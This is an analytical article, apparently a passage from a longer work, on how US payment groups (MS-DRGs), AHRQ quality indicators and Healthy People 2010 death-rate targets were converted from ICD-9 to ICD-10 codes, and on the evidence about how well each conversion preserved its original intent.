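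When one new code matched old codes on two competing lists, CMS usually followed the old code that was far more common in Medicare's records. If neither was far more common, it chose the one closest in meaning. The new codes for cutting out tissue under the skin covered both wound cleaning, with 104,156 records in a year, and other soft-tissue operations, with 16,324. CMS assigned them to the wound-cleaning group, although the old code for other soft-tissue operations was closer in meaning. The new code K22.8 covered both bleeding of the oesophagus, with 10,167 records, and other diseases of the oesophagus, with 8,685. Because those counts were close, CMS went by meaning and chose other diseases. On those counts, choosing bleeding would have kept the old classification for more records.

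Some merged codes raised payments. Unspecified septicaemia counted as an MCC under the old rules, and bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) did not. In this first conversion, one new code covered both, and CMS made it an MCC because septicaemia was about five times as common. A hospital would then receive credit for a major complication when a patient had only bacteraemia.

CMS had to change some of the logic. It added searches for clusters and changed the rules for childbirth. Many old pregnancy codes recorded whether the patient gave birth during the stay, while the new ones record the trimester, so the grouper now had to check the procedures for a delivery. Other new codes combine a disease with its complication. Hardened coronary arteries with unstable angina used to take two codes, and the second counted as a CC. ICD-10 uses a single code for both, so the grouper has to treat that principal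 diagnosis as if a CC were also present.

The whole conversion took about 18 months. In a trial on the digestive system, the GEMs supplied 95 per cent of the replacements without changes, and clinical reviewers altered the other 5 per cent. CMS could have avoided rewriting the grouper by mapping the new codes back to the old ones, but it objected that nobody would maintain the old codes, that fewer and fewer people would understand them, and that an insurer using them could never take advantage of the detail in the new ones.

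### Eleven million stays, grouped three ways

Mills and colleagues, who worked at 3M Health Information Systems, tested both strategies on Medicare hospital stays from the 2009 fiscal year. No large set of real ICD-10 records existed, so they used the GEMs to translate each old record into a plausible new one. They grouped about 10.9 million stays from 3,383 hospitals in three ways. They ran the original records through the old grouper as a baseline, and the simulated ICD-10 records through the converted grouper. Finally, they translated the simulated records back into old codes with CMS's Reimbursement Map, which gives one old translation for each new code, and ran the results through the old grouper.

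| Method | Stays that changed group | Change in total payments |
|---|---|---|
| Native conversion of the MS-DRGs | 1.68% | +0.05% |
| Backward map into the old MS-DRGs | 3.66% | −0.34% |
| The same backward map into the old APR DRGs | 4.90% | not reported |

Native conversion moved about 184,000 stays to different payment groups, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and hospitals as a whole received about $59 million more. The backward map moved about 400,000 stays and cost hospitals about $400 million. Its errors tended to put stays in groups that paid less. Every type of hospital in the study lost money under the map, between 0.14 and 0.46 per cent, while the changes under native conversion ranged from a loss of 0.01 per cent to a gain of 0.18 per cent.

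Mills and colleagues attribute the map's worse performance mainly to its translating each new code into the same old code in every rule. Suppose a new code N replaces two old codes, X and Y, which lead to different payments. Of 100 patients admitted because of N, 90 would have had code X. Of another 100 with N as a secondary diagnosis, 80 would have had code Y. Mapping every N to X misplaces 10 patients in the first set and 80 in the second, while mapping every N to Y misplaces 90 and 20. With native conversion, N can replace X on the list of principal diagnoses and Y on the list of secondary ones, which misplaces only 10 and 20. CMS had the data to make such choices because it counted how often each old code appeared in each group and checked whether the code had affected the outcome.

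A map that translates one code at a time also mistranslates clusters, which are groups of codes that together describe one procedure. It turns the two new codes for closing a stoma into the old codes for an intestinal repair and a stoma revision, and never recovers the old code for closure.

The Reimbursement Map was a favourable case for backward mapping, because its makers had designed it for hospital inpatients. About 5 per cent of the new codes could be translated into several old codes, and for these the makers chose the old code that appeared most often in inpatient records, even if another was closer in meaning. Mills and colleagues warn that the map could therefore work badly for outpatient care. To illustrate the danger of using a map for another purpose, they applied it to the All Patient Refined DRGs (APR DRGs), a different grouping system common in Medicaid and private insurance,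 and 4.90 per cent of stays changed group.

Mills and colleagues conclude that a crosswalk has to fit its use. The reasoning is sound, but the APR DRG result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. These groups have four levels of severity, so a small change in a patient's codes is more likely to move the patient to another group. Some of the extra movement might have occurred even with a map made for APR DRGs, which they did not test. The principle also applies beyond payment. For example, the most common meaning of a code among hospital patients may be the wrong choice for a hospital quality measure that concerns the rarer one.

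### How much the simulation shows

The simulated records came from the same GEMs that CMS had used to convert the grouper, so some mistakes could cancel out. Suppose the GEMs wrongly paired an old code for one disease with a new code for another, in both directions. The simulation would put the wrong new code on the patient's record, but the converted grouper would have the same wrong code on its list and would still assign the stay to the right group. A real coder, reading the patient's notes, would write the correct new code and might get a different result. The 1.68 per cent therefore partly measures the GEMs' internal consistency. The backward map also drew on the GEMs, so the comparison between the strategies is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

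For about 19 per cent of the code translations, the old record lacked a detail that ICD-10 requires, such as left or right, and the program filled it in at random. Mills and colleagues argue that this could not affect the groups, because the converted grouper ignores any detail that the old codes did not record. That holds for a grouper built to copy the old one, but the random choices mean that the simulated records could not be used to test a grouper that uses the new detail.

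The estimate also did not account for changes in coders' behaviour, as Mills and colleagues acknowledge. Hospitals choose the codes that determine their payments, so once they know which new codes count as MCCs, they have a reason to look for and document the conditions those codes describe.

Mills, Butler and colleagues later repeated the test of native conversion on 10.8 million stays in *Estimating the Impact of the Transition to ICD-10 on Medicare Inpatient Hospital*, written when the switch was due in 2014. They found that about 1 per cent of stays changed group and that payments fell by 0.04 per cent, or four cents in every $100. A CMS presentation with the same title, given in March 2015, a little over six months before the switch, reported 1.07 per cent and the same fall in payments. The drop from the earlier test's 1.68 per cent does not prove that the converted grouper had become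 more faithful, because the researchers had also changed their rules for simulating the records.

Those rules had a large effect. When Mills and colleagues reran their later test with a cruder translation that forced each old code into exactly one new code, the share of stays that changed group rose from 1 to 4.5 per cent. When CMS used only the old-to-new GEM, 6.5 per cent of stays changed group and eight payment groups lost all their cases. The way researchers produced the records could therefore affect the results more than the choice between native conversion and a backward map had in 2011.

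Dual coding avoids this problem, since people code the same medical notes in both systems. In a pilot study that CMS described, coders did this for 100 cases, and 20 appeared to change group. In 18 of those, one coder had missed clinical facts that the other noticed; the ICD-9 coder missed them in nine cases and the ICD-10 coder in the other nine. Only two cases changed group because of the codes themselves. Two in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, which is too wide a range to confirm or contradict the simulations. The pilot does suggest that ordinary disagreement between coders causes far more stays to change group than the new classification does.

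### Why some stays had to change group

ICD-10 added detail, but some of its codes combine or drop distinctions on which the old payments depended, so a perfect copy of the old grouper was not possible. According to CMS, about 93 per cent of the new codes presented no such difficulty.

The new code F32.9 covers two diagnoses that used to have separate codes. Major depression without further details counted as a CC, and depression not classified elsewhere did not. Depression not classified elsewhere was about ten times as common, so the converted grouper does not count F32.9 as a CC. When depression is the reason for admission, the same choice moves patients who used to have the code for major depression to a lower-paying group. Native conversion allowed separate choices for CC status and for depression as the reason for admission, but here both followed the same old code.

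"Malignant" hypertension, once a separate diagnosis that counted as a CC, has no distinct code in ICD-10. Mills and colleagues found that this omission caused 67 per cent of the moves out of the group for heart failure with a CC.

Other changes are harder to call errors. The old system had separate codes for flare-ups of two forms of COPD, obstructive bronchitis and obstructive asthma. If a patient had both, one could serve as the principal diagnosis and the other as a complication or comorbidity (CC), which raised the payment. ICD-10 gives both the same code, so the CC and its added payment disappear. But the CC list was meant to pay more for patients with additional illnesses, and it is debatable whether a second label for COPD ever described one.

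Even new instructions to coders can change the payment group for a hospital stay. When a patient with cancer was admitted for treatment of anaemia, most old records listed the anaemia first. ICD-10's guidelines put the cancer first, which generally moves the stay to a higher-paying group. A crosswalk between codes would not show this, because the old codes for anaemia and cancer can each match a new code exactly while their order changes.

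### After October 2015

Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of Medicare hospital claims from 2012 to 2015 in which the recorded frequency of some diagnoses changed abruptly when the new codes arrived. The changes ranged from a fall of 8.9 per cent for irregular heartbeats to a rise of 10.9 per cent for psychoses. In a sample of a million patients of the US veterans' health service, the recorded rates of most of 34 chronic conditions stayed largely consistent, but Alzheimer's disease became more likely to be recorded and arthritis less likely.

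These figures are compatible with the forecast of a 1 per cent shift between payment groups. A diagnosis can become more common in the records without changing any payment, if its new code is on the same list as the old one or if the patient already has another CC. The jumps alone do not show whether the GEMs, the coders or the new definitions caused them, and Kusnoor and colleagues report that researchers had generally not established the cause.

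There was less evidence about the financial effects. A consulting firm reviewed more than 30,000 Maryland hospital records from the first nine months under the new codes and recommended coding changes in 16 per cent of cases, all of which would have affected the patient's severity level or APR DRG. The average correction changed case mix, a measure of how costly a hospital's patients are expected to be, by 0.341 points, compared with 0.297 under the old codes. The firm did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. In a survey of 360 doctors' practices, 60 per cent reported no effect on monthly revenue, but doctors' bills do not pass through the MS-DRG grouper. Kusnoor and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that the switch was harmful or beneficial overall.

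CMS meant the copied grouper to be temporary. It planned to collect ICD-10 claims first, because a redesign needs new weights as well as new lists, and then propose payment groups that used the added detail. To pay a different amount for Crohn's disease with an abscess, Medicare would have to know what those patients cost to treat, and the old records did not distinguish them. Mills and colleagues expected the redesign to begin once real claims became available. The redesign could deliberately move many patients between groups, so the share of stays that kept their old group would no longer measure success.

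## Hospital quality measures rewritten by purpose

CMS copied its payment groups first and left the redesign for later. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), another part of the US health department, attempted both at once with its Quality Indicators, 101 measures of health care quality. It wrote a "legacy" version that stayed as close as possible to the old definitions and an "enhanced" version that used the new codes to better serve each measure's purpose.

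AHRQ first released the indicators between 2001 and 2003. Hospitals use them to find problems, public agencies publish the results, and some insurers consider them when deciding what to pay. Some indicators count admissions that better care outside hospital might have prevented, such as those for asthma. Others cover deaths in hospital, the use of particular procedures, complications of treatment, and the care of children. Most of the indicators are rates. The rate of hip fractures after surgery, for example, is the number of surgical patients who broke a hip in hospital divided by the number at risk, leaving out anyone who arrived with a broken hip.

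A computer calculates these rates from the codes on hospital records, so nobody has to read the patients' notes. Each clinical concept is therefore represented by a set of codes. "Hip fracture", for example, used to be a set of 18 codes. Utter, Cox and colleagues, who did the conversion for AHRQ, counted 212 such sets in *Conversion of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's Quality Indicators* (2018), the largest with 1,759 codes. A set only approximates its concept, and how well depends on the rest of the measure. The indicator for bleeding after surgery counts a patient only if the record has both a diagnosis of bleeding and a procedure to treat it. The list of procedures can be broad because the diagnosis already narrows the cases.

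### Three statements of intent

The National Quality Forum, a non-profit organisation, endorses quality measures for use across the United States. In its *ICD-10-CM/PCS Coding Maintenance Operational Guidance* (2010), an expert panel advised developers to examine each measure's original purpose and choose new codes on that basis, using a crosswalk only to narrow the options.

The owner of a measure then had to choose one of three statements:

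- The goal was to convert the measure to the new codes, fully consistent with its original intent.
- The goal was to use the more specific codes to form a new version, still fully consistent with the original intent.
- The intent had changed. The Forum would then treat the measure as new and consider retiring the original.

The National Quality Forum's *Inclusion of ICD-10 Codes in Measures Using ICD-9 Codes* required owners to make this choice from April 2013. They could state the intent with just one of the three sentences, but they also had to submit the old and new codes, the credentials of any experts who had helped, and a summary of outside comments.

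The panel also asked developers to check for a "material change", which the Forum defines as a change in how hospitals rank against each other. The best check would be dual coding, with both versions of a measure applied to the same patients. But the panel had no suitable data, and nobody knew how large a discrepancy to tolerate. It let developers rely on "face validity" instead, meaning that clinical and coding experts had reviewed the codes and found that they matched the concept. AHRQ (2013) planned to test its indicators on dual-coded records, but Utter and colleagues report that large sets of such records never became available and that they had to use small local or regional sets.

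### From 212 sets to two versions

AHRQ chose both statements said to express the original intent, one for each version. Its contractors began with the GEMs, the crosswalk CMS had used for payments, and searched it in both directions.

In the autumn of 2012, 77 doctors, nurses, coders and users of the data reviewed the results in ten groups. AHRQ's team explained what each set was for, and the experts recommended codes to add or remove. Two doctors and a coding specialist then sorted the recommendations into three levels. Some removed codes that had never belonged in a measure, such as one for an adult disease in a set for children, and these changes produced the legacy version. Others expressed a concept more precisely than the old codes could, and these went into the enhanced version. The rest would have reopened choices AHRQ made when it first designed the indicators, so the team postponed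 them.

In a third review, the team checked that the ten groups had treated similar cases alike. They also asked surgeons whether some of the procedures in the new system were possible. One code, for example, describes removing the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, through a natural or artificial opening.

Even the legacy version needed many judgements about intent. The team removed codes from 84 of the automatically mapped sets, including 1,641 codes from one set, and added codes to 11. The enhanced version differed from the automatic mapping in 118 sets, or 56 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 115, or 54 per cent, and Utter and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

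The legacy and enhanced versions differed from each other in 46 sets. Because an indicator uses several sets and many indicators share them, this affected 67 of the 101 indicators. The team expected most of the differences to have little effect on the rates, but it identified some that might matter:

| Indicator | Change in the enhanced version | Expected effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture after surgery | Adds fractures linked to osteoporosis | May be higher |
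| Admissions for asthma | Drops mild asthma | Appreciably lower |
| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | Adds failed attempts to the denominator | May be substantially lower |
| Respiratory failure after surgery | Drops ventilation for under 24 hours | May be moderately lower |
| Low birth weight | Drops babies recorded as "light" or "small" with no weight given | Slightly lower |

### Hip fractures and asthma

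The 18 old codes for hip fracture became 216 new ones. Many of the new codes only add details, such as which side the fracture is on and whether the bone has moved out of place. Those details don't matter to a measure of patient safety, so the team could group these codes. Fractures in patients with osteoporosis were harder to handle.

Both systems have codes for pathological fractures, which occur because disease has weakened the bone. The old indicator left them out. If a patient with osteoporosis fell on the ward and broke a hip, a coder using the old system might well have recorded an ordinary hip fracture, which the indicator would have counted. ICD-10 has codes that combine osteoporosis with a current fracture, and Utter and colleagues expected coders to use them often for fractures that happen in hospital. A list without pathological fractures would then miss this patient, so AHRQ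 added the combined codes to the enhanced version.

The legacy version better preserves the old indicator's verdicts on codes, because it still excludes pathological fractures. The enhanced version may better preserve the verdicts on patients, because it still counts the person who fell. But it also counts a patient whose weakened hip broke without a fall, whom the old indicator would have left out if the coder had recorded the fracture as pathological.

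The figures for births after a caesarean could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose 100 women who have had a caesarean give birth again. Of these, 20 give birth vaginally, 20 try to but need another caesarean, and 60 have a planned caesarean. If the records of the 20 whose attempt failed show the earlier caesarean only through a new code for a failed attempt, the legacy version leaves these women out and gives a vaginal birth rate of 20 in 80, or 25 per cent. The enhanced version includes them and gives 20 in 100, or 20 per cent.

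The new codes distinguish mild asthma from more severe forms, and the enhanced version of the indicator excludes the mild cases, which the old version counted. The indicator's purpose could support either version. The team called the concept "asthma requiring hospitalization", and a mild case arguably does not require it. But the indicator is meant to find admissions that better care outside hospital could have prevented, and an admission for mild asthma looks like one of the easiest to prevent.

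The choice can also change which places look worse. Suppose two counties have equal populations. The first has 100 asthma admissions, 60 of them mild, and the second has 80, 10 of them mild. The legacy version counts every admission, so the first county has the higher rate, by 100 to 80. The enhanced version leaves out the mild ones, so the second county has the higher rate, by 70 to 40. A reversal like this among hospitals would be a material change by the Forum's definition, yet AHRQ declared both versions fully consistent with the original intent. Both could be consistent with it if the people who designed the indicator had no view about mild asthma, which their codes gave them no way to single out.

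### Concepts that lost their codes

Five of the 212 sets had no workable translation, which affected 22 indicators. One cause was that the new procedure codes record what a surgeon did but not why.

The indicator for wound dehiscence, in which a surgical wound reopens, had relied on one old code for reclosing the abdominal wall after dehiscence. The new codes for closing the abdominal wall apply whatever the reason, so the team rebuilt the concept by requiring two codes together: a diagnosis of a disrupted internal surgical wound and a procedure to close the abdominal wall after the original operation. AHRQ's *PSI 14 Postoperative Wound Dehiscence Rate* (2016) uses this definition, and AHRQ's *PSI 14 Postoperative Wound Dehiscence Rate* (2024) still combines a diagnosis with a procedure. The pair expresses the original idea well, but the hospital must record both codes. A patient whose record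 shows the repair without the diagnosis would have counted under the old code but no longer does.

Another indicator covered incidental appendectomy, the removal of an appendix during an operation for something else. ICD-10 does not distinguish this from any other removal of an appendix, so the team's definition would count an appendectomy if the patient had no diagnosis of appendicitis and no other operation that normally includes removing the appendix, such as removal of the right side of the colon. This could also count a patient whose surgeon operated for suspected appendicitis and found a healthy appendix, even though that appendectomy was not incidental.

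Three indicators of caesarean and vaginal births had excluded breech deliveries, in which a baby is born bottom or feet first. The new procedure codes cannot identify these deliveries, and Utter and colleagues found no remedy. Diagnosis codes for breech presentation describe how the baby was lying, but a baby lying that way may still be born head first or by caesarean. The three indicators do use a list of diagnoses that includes abnormal presentation. AHRQ was still correcting that list a decade after the switch, when it added 17 codes, according to AHRQ's *Inpatient Quality Indicators (IQI) Log of Coding Updates and Revisions* (2025).

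Other losses were easier to repair. Some indicators for children had used a group of old codes to help identify newborns. The team could use the baby's age in days, the type of admission or a diagnosis of live birth instead.

In one case, the classification changed to suit the people who measured quality. The 2016 edition of the new codes merged bleeding after a procedure with haematoma, a collection of blood in the tissue. Clinicians and advocates of quality monitoring objected, and the committee that maintains the codes separated the two in the 2017 edition. People who rely on an official classification can ask for a lost distinction to be restored, an option de Blanc's robot did not have.

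### Rates before and after the switch

Some of the best evidence about converted measures comes from research on severe maternal morbidity, which means unexpected, life-threatening complications during a hospital stay to give birth. Although it is not one of AHRQ's 101 indicators, researchers measure it in the same way, with sets of codes. A 2021 study found that the recorded rate fell by 6 cases per 10,000 deliveries when hospitals adopted ICD-10 in October 2015. The drop means either that childbirth suddenly became safer or that the new codes missed cases.

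Hirai, Owens and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US*, repeated the analysis with a revised list of codes, whose translations they had checked in both directions. They used records of about 6 million deliveries between 2012 and 2019, and estimated the sudden change at the switch separately from the trends before and after it. When they used only the years in the earlier study, the change was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.1 to 4.1. Because the list of codes was the only remaining difference between the studies, the fall found earlier seems to have come from a poor translation of the codes.

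Over the full period, the estimated change was −3.2 per 10,000, with an interval from −6.9 to 0.6. The result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a loss of nearly a tenth of the cases. Deaths in hospital, which do not depend on diagnosis codes, did not change significantly at the switch, and neither did the two complications whose codes had one-to-one translations.

The recorded rates of some individual complications also changed more than the total did. The rate of disseminated intravascular coagulation, a dangerous clotting disorder, fell by 7.9 per 10,000 at the switch. The recorded rate of eclampsia, which causes seizures, rose by 4.3 per 10,000, then returned to about its old level within three years. Someone who used the overall rate as a target could continue with little change, but a hospital programme to reduce the clotting disorder would seem to have succeeded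 immediately.

Hirai and colleagues revised both the old list and the new one. They added 23 codes to the old list and removed 11, and added 83 codes to the new list and removed 16. The steady rate therefore shows that their two revised lists agree, but not that the new list matches the measure as originally written.

One study compared AHRQ's new safety indicators with a separate register of surgical complications. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety website, patients whom the indicators did not flag usually had no complication, but the indicators were not accurate enough to be a hospital's only way of finding complications. The old indicators also flagged some patients wrongly, and a translation that preserved every old result would have preserved those errors. Stocking (2020) reports that in studies of respiratory failure after surgery under the old codes,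 chart reviewers confirmed between 67 and 83 per cent of the flagged cases.

### Whether the experts recovered the intent

A steady rate can show that an indicator still counts about as many patients, and accurate flags can show that the patients it flags really had the complication. Neither is direct evidence of what an indicator's designers intended, such as whether they wanted the asthma indicator to count mild cases.

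The experts postponed proposals to redesign the indicators, which is the best evidence that they tried to recover the old intent. But the same small team decided which proposals were redesigns, and it moved some proposals between the "enhanced" and "postponed" levels during its third review. AHRQ also said the enhanced changes covered concepts that the old definitions lacked and that were "now desirable to include". A concept can be desirable now without having been part of the original purpose, although AHRQ maintained that the changes fitted that purpose.

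The review also led the team to correct the old definitions. The team found three software errors, and in 13 cases it changed the old codes after what Utter and colleagues call clarification or reinterpretation of the original concept. They do not report how many of the 13 were clarifications, which recover what the designers meant, and how many were reinterpretations, which may replace it. To tell them apart, one would need a record from 2001 to 2003 of what the designers had considered and rejected, and the Forum did not require owners to submit one.

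Sometimes a measure's purpose is clear enough to show that one of its rules is wrong. AHRQ's indicator for pressure ulcers is meant to count severe ulcers that develop in hospital. Until 2022, it left out any patient who had arrived with a severe ulcer, even if another later developed elsewhere on the body. The old codes recorded an ulcer's stage and location separately, so they could not show which of a patient's two ulcers was severe. ICD-10 combines stage and location in one code, which eventually allowed AHRQ to assess each part of the body separately. AHRQ made the change because the earlier rule did not match the clinical intent, according to its *Patient Safety Indicators (PSI) Log of Coding Updates and Revisions* (2024).

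Researchers can avoid the question by starting again. In *Deriving ICD-10 Codes for Patient Safety Indicators for Large-scale Surveillance*, Southern, Burnand and colleagues developed new safety indicators from hospital data that showed when each diagnosis arose, so they did not have to claim that their indicators had the same intent as AHRQ's.

In 2023 AHRQ broadened the hip fracture indicator, adding 3,008 codes for other fractures and renaming it the "In-Hospital Fall-Associated Fracture Rate". It kept hip fractures as a separate component, so users could still examine them alone. For comparisons over time, AHRQ's *v2023 PSI08 Expansion FAQ* recommends the latest software, which also works on older records and so applies the new definition to every year.

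In 2025 AHRQ removed 58 codes from the indicator. *AHRQ releases 2025 PSI update, containing 40 coding changes*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, describes them as related to osteoporotic pathological fractures. Murphy writes in *Version 25 of AHRQ Patient Safety Indicators (PSI)* that the osteoporotic fractures were all outside the hip, and that AHRQ removed them because they occur spontaneously and are not the hospital's fault. The same argument could apply to the osteoporotic hip fractures that AHRQ had added in 2016 to avoid missing patients who fell. An indicator of preventable injuries has reason to include patients who fell and to exclude those whose bones broke on their own, but a code that combines osteoporosis with a fracture does not show which happened.

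## Death-rate targets restated after causes of death were reclassified

AHRQ's experts had little evidence of what the designers of an old indicator had wanted. The officials who set national targets for US death rates left a better record. Next to each target they stated the method used to set it, such as a 21 per cent improvement, and they could go back to that method when a new classification of causes of death shifted the rates.

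The targets were part of Healthy People 2010, a US government programme of numerical health goals for the decade to 2010. Each measurable objective had a starting value, called the baseline, and a target. In the edition of November 2000, the baseline for cancer was 202.4 deaths per 100,000 people in 1998, and the target was 159.9. About 40 objectives concerned deaths, and most of these used age-adjusted rates, which assume a fixed mix of ages so that an ageing population does not raise them. The programme's current edition also sets baselines and targets. ODPHP's *Reduce homicides*, a page from the federal office in charge, gives a baseline of 5.9 homicides per 100,000 in 2018 and a target of 5.5.

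The original baselines came from deaths in 1997 and 1998, which the United States coded under ICD-9. It switched to ICD-10 for deaths from January 1999. Healthy People 2010 warned that the old baselines would not be strictly comparable with later data. Without an adjustment, officials would judge targets set under ICD-9 by deaths coded under ICD-10.

### How a death gets its cause

On a US death certificate, the doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to the death and, separately, other conditions that contributed. Coders, or more often software, then choose a single underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. Most of the programme's death rates are based only on that cause. ICD-10 changed the rules for choosing the underlying cause and expanded the list of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000.

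ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a direct consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a certificate gives pneumonia as the cause of death and a stroke as a contributing condition, a death that used to count as pneumonia may now count as a stroke. ICD-10 also assigns more deaths to Alzheimer's disease, because it classifies any mention of Alzheimer's as the disease. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis and counted "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia.

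### The same certificates, coded twice

Statisticians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measured these effects by dual coding. They took certificates for deaths in 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again in ICD-10. For each cause they then calculated a comparability ratio:

C = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, counted 19,121 deaths from Alzheimer's disease under ICD–9 and 29,707 under ICD–10, a ratio of 1.5536. The ratio was preliminary because the study covered only 1.85 million deaths, 80 per cent of the year's total. The software had rejected many certificates, and staff had coded only a few of those by hand in time. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File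 on Comparability*, describe the complete file, which has both codes for 99.1 per cent of 2,318,212 deaths. This file is much stronger evidence than the simulated records CMS used to test its payment groups.

The final ratios, which appear in CDC's *Comparability ratio*, are mostly close to the preliminary ones:

| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio | Effect of ICD-10, by the final ratio |
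|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 1.5812 | 58% more deaths |
| Kidney disease (nephritis and related conditions) | 1.2320 | 1.2555 | 26% more |
| Chronic lower respiratory diseases | 1.0478 | 1.0411 | 4% more |
| Diabetes | 1.0082 | 1.0193 | 2% more |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | 1.0093 | 1% more |
| Suicide | 0.9962 | 1.0022 | Almost none |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | 0.9852 | 1.5% fewer |
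| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.6974 | 30% fewer |

The statisticians also had to distinguish changes in coding from changes in the published lists of causes. The old list combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical care, and the new one separates them. The statisticians therefore worked out which old codes belonged in each category of the new list. Otherwise, deaths from accidents would have seemed to fall partly because the category had become narrower.

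In one case, officials changed the coding rule itself. ICD-10 counted a death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate specified a motor vehicle, which cut the recorded number by 15 per cent. The United States decided to accept certificates that placed the accident on a road or highway, and Anderson and colleagues report that this raised the comparability ratio from 0.8527 to 0.9754.

### Deaths that move in both directions

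A comparability ratio measures only the net change. In the preliminary study, heart disease had a net loss of 8,841 deaths out of 624,405. Since 98 per cent of the deaths originally coded as heart disease stayed in the category, about 12,500 left it and roughly 3,600 must have come in from other causes. Most of those that left had been coded as cardiac arrest, which does not count under ICD-10 if the certificate lists something more specific. Many of those that came in had been coded as pneumonia.

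The number of kidney cancer deaths was 9,521 under both revisions, a ratio of exactly 1, but some certificates changed classification. The ratio's published standard error is 0.0022, and it would be zero if none had changed. By the usual formula for the error of a ratio, about 220 deaths left the category and the same number joined it.

The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 reclassified some pneumonia deaths as cancer deaths and some cancer deaths as HIV deaths. Deaths moved from cancer to HIV because ICD-10 accepts that any cancer can result from HIV infection, while ICD-9 accepted only a few kinds. Total cancer deaths hardly changed, but some of the benefit of better HIV treatment, which would once have lowered the recorded cancer rate slightly, now appears in the HIV rate.

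### Keeping the percentage

CDC published a technical document for each objective. CDC's *Healthy People 2010 Operational Definition* for cancer replaces the 1998 baseline of 202.4 with a 1999 baseline of 200.8, and scales the target to match:

159.9 × 200.8 ÷ 202.4 = 158.6

The planned reduction stayed at 21 per cent after the revision. For the lung disease COPD among people aged 45 and over, CDC raised the baseline death rate from 119.4 to 123.9 and the target from 60.0 to 62.3, so the planned reduction was still about half.

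CDC chose to preserve the percentage reduction rather than the number of deaths prevented per 100,000. The original COPD target would have reduced the rate by 59.4 deaths per 100,000, and the new one reduces it by 61.6. Keeping the reduction at 59.4 would have put the new target at 64.5. The written method supports CDC's choice because it gives the aim as a 50 per cent improvement.

For diabetes, CDC moved the baseline from 75 to 77 and the target from 45 to 46, which keeps the reduction at about 40 per cent. But the same document gives the method as a 43 per cent improvement, which would have required a target of about 43 at first and 44 after the revision. CDC kept the proportion between the published numbers, so it also kept their original discrepancy with the stated method, whether that came from a mistake or an unrecorded decision.

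For many of the injury targets, officials used another method, called "better than the best". They chose a target for the whole population that was better than the current rate of the best-performing racial or ethnic group, in line with the programme's goal of eliminating health disparities. For unintentional injuries, the baseline rose from 35.0 to 35.3 while the target fell from 17.5 to 17.1. CDC describes the new target as proportionally adjusted by the original method, but a proportional adjustment would have raised it. The target could have fallen if officials had instead looked up the best group's rate again, but CDC does not show the calculation. For these objectives, officials may have preserved the comparison with the best-off group and let the percentage reduction change.

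The programme considered its goals unchanged. In the midcourse review of Healthy People 2010, *Objectives and Subobjectives* lists the restated injury targets under the heading "no change in objective", with a note that the data had been updated.

### How much of each revision was coding

CDC's documents attribute the new baselines to the change of classification. But the baseline year also moved to 1999 so that the programme could follow a single classification through the decade. The difference between the old and new baselines therefore includes any real change in death rates over the intervening year, or two years for diabetes.

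Multiplying the old baseline by the comparability ratio, C, estimates what it would have been under ICD-10, which separates the effect of reclassification from the rest of the difference. The rest is mostly a change in mortality, but it may also reflect new population estimates, which the programme planned to use when they became available. The table uses the final ratios.

| Objective | Old baseline | Old baseline × C | 1999 baseline | Change from coding | Remaining change |
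|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 202.4 | 204.3 | 200.8 | +1.9 | −3.5 |
| COPD, age 45 and over | 119.4 | 124.3 | 123.9 | +4.9 | −0.4 |
| Diabetes | 75 | 76.4 | 77 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| Unintentional injuries | 35.0 | 35.9 | 35.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Firearm deaths | 11.3 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Suicide | 11.3 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 explains the whole rise in the COPD baseline. It cannot explain the fall in the cancer baseline, because ICD-10 assigns slightly more deaths to cancer than ICD-9 did. It also explains almost none of the fall in the firearm and suicide baselines, although CDC attributes both new baselines to the reclassification. The suicide document gives the old suicide codes as 140–209, which are the codes for cancer, so someone probably copied a standard paragraph from one objective to the next.

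Two of these estimates are rough. The ratio for chronic lower respiratory diseases covers people of all ages and includes asthma, which the COPD objective excludes. The diabetes objective counts every death certificate that mentions diabetes, while the ratio covers only deaths with diabetes as the underlying cause. Anderson and colleagues trace most of the increase in diabetes deaths to the new rules for choosing the underlying cause, which should not affect a count of every mention. The coding effect may therefore be smaller than 1.4, but it is hard to say more because the baselines are rounded to whole numbers.

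### Multiplying the old figures instead

Officials could have kept 1998 as the baseline year and multiplied both the baseline and the target by C. The cancer figures would then be 204.3 and 161.4, still a reduction of 21 per cent. The official target of 158.6 is 22.4 per cent below 204.3. Moving the baseline year therefore made the target a little stricter, because any progress between 1998 and 1999 no longer counted towards it.

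The difference is larger for firearm deaths. Multiplication would have left the target at 4.1, and the fall from 11.3 to 10.3 would have been about 14 per cent of the reduction needed. The official revision set the target at 3.6 and reset measured progress to zero.

Some agencies multiplied earlier death counts by a ratio to make them comparable with later ones. In *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death*, the Wisconsin Department of Health Services tells readers to multiply the state's 317 septicaemia deaths in 1998 by 1.19, which gives about 377, before comparing them with the 1999 figure.

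For a national programme, however, a 1999 baseline had advantages. It was a direct count, and officials could calculate it separately for each racial and ethnic group. The programme set many of its targets by the best-performing group, so it needed reliable rates for every group. CDC cautions that the national ratios may not suit particular ages, races or sexes, because causes of death differ between groups.

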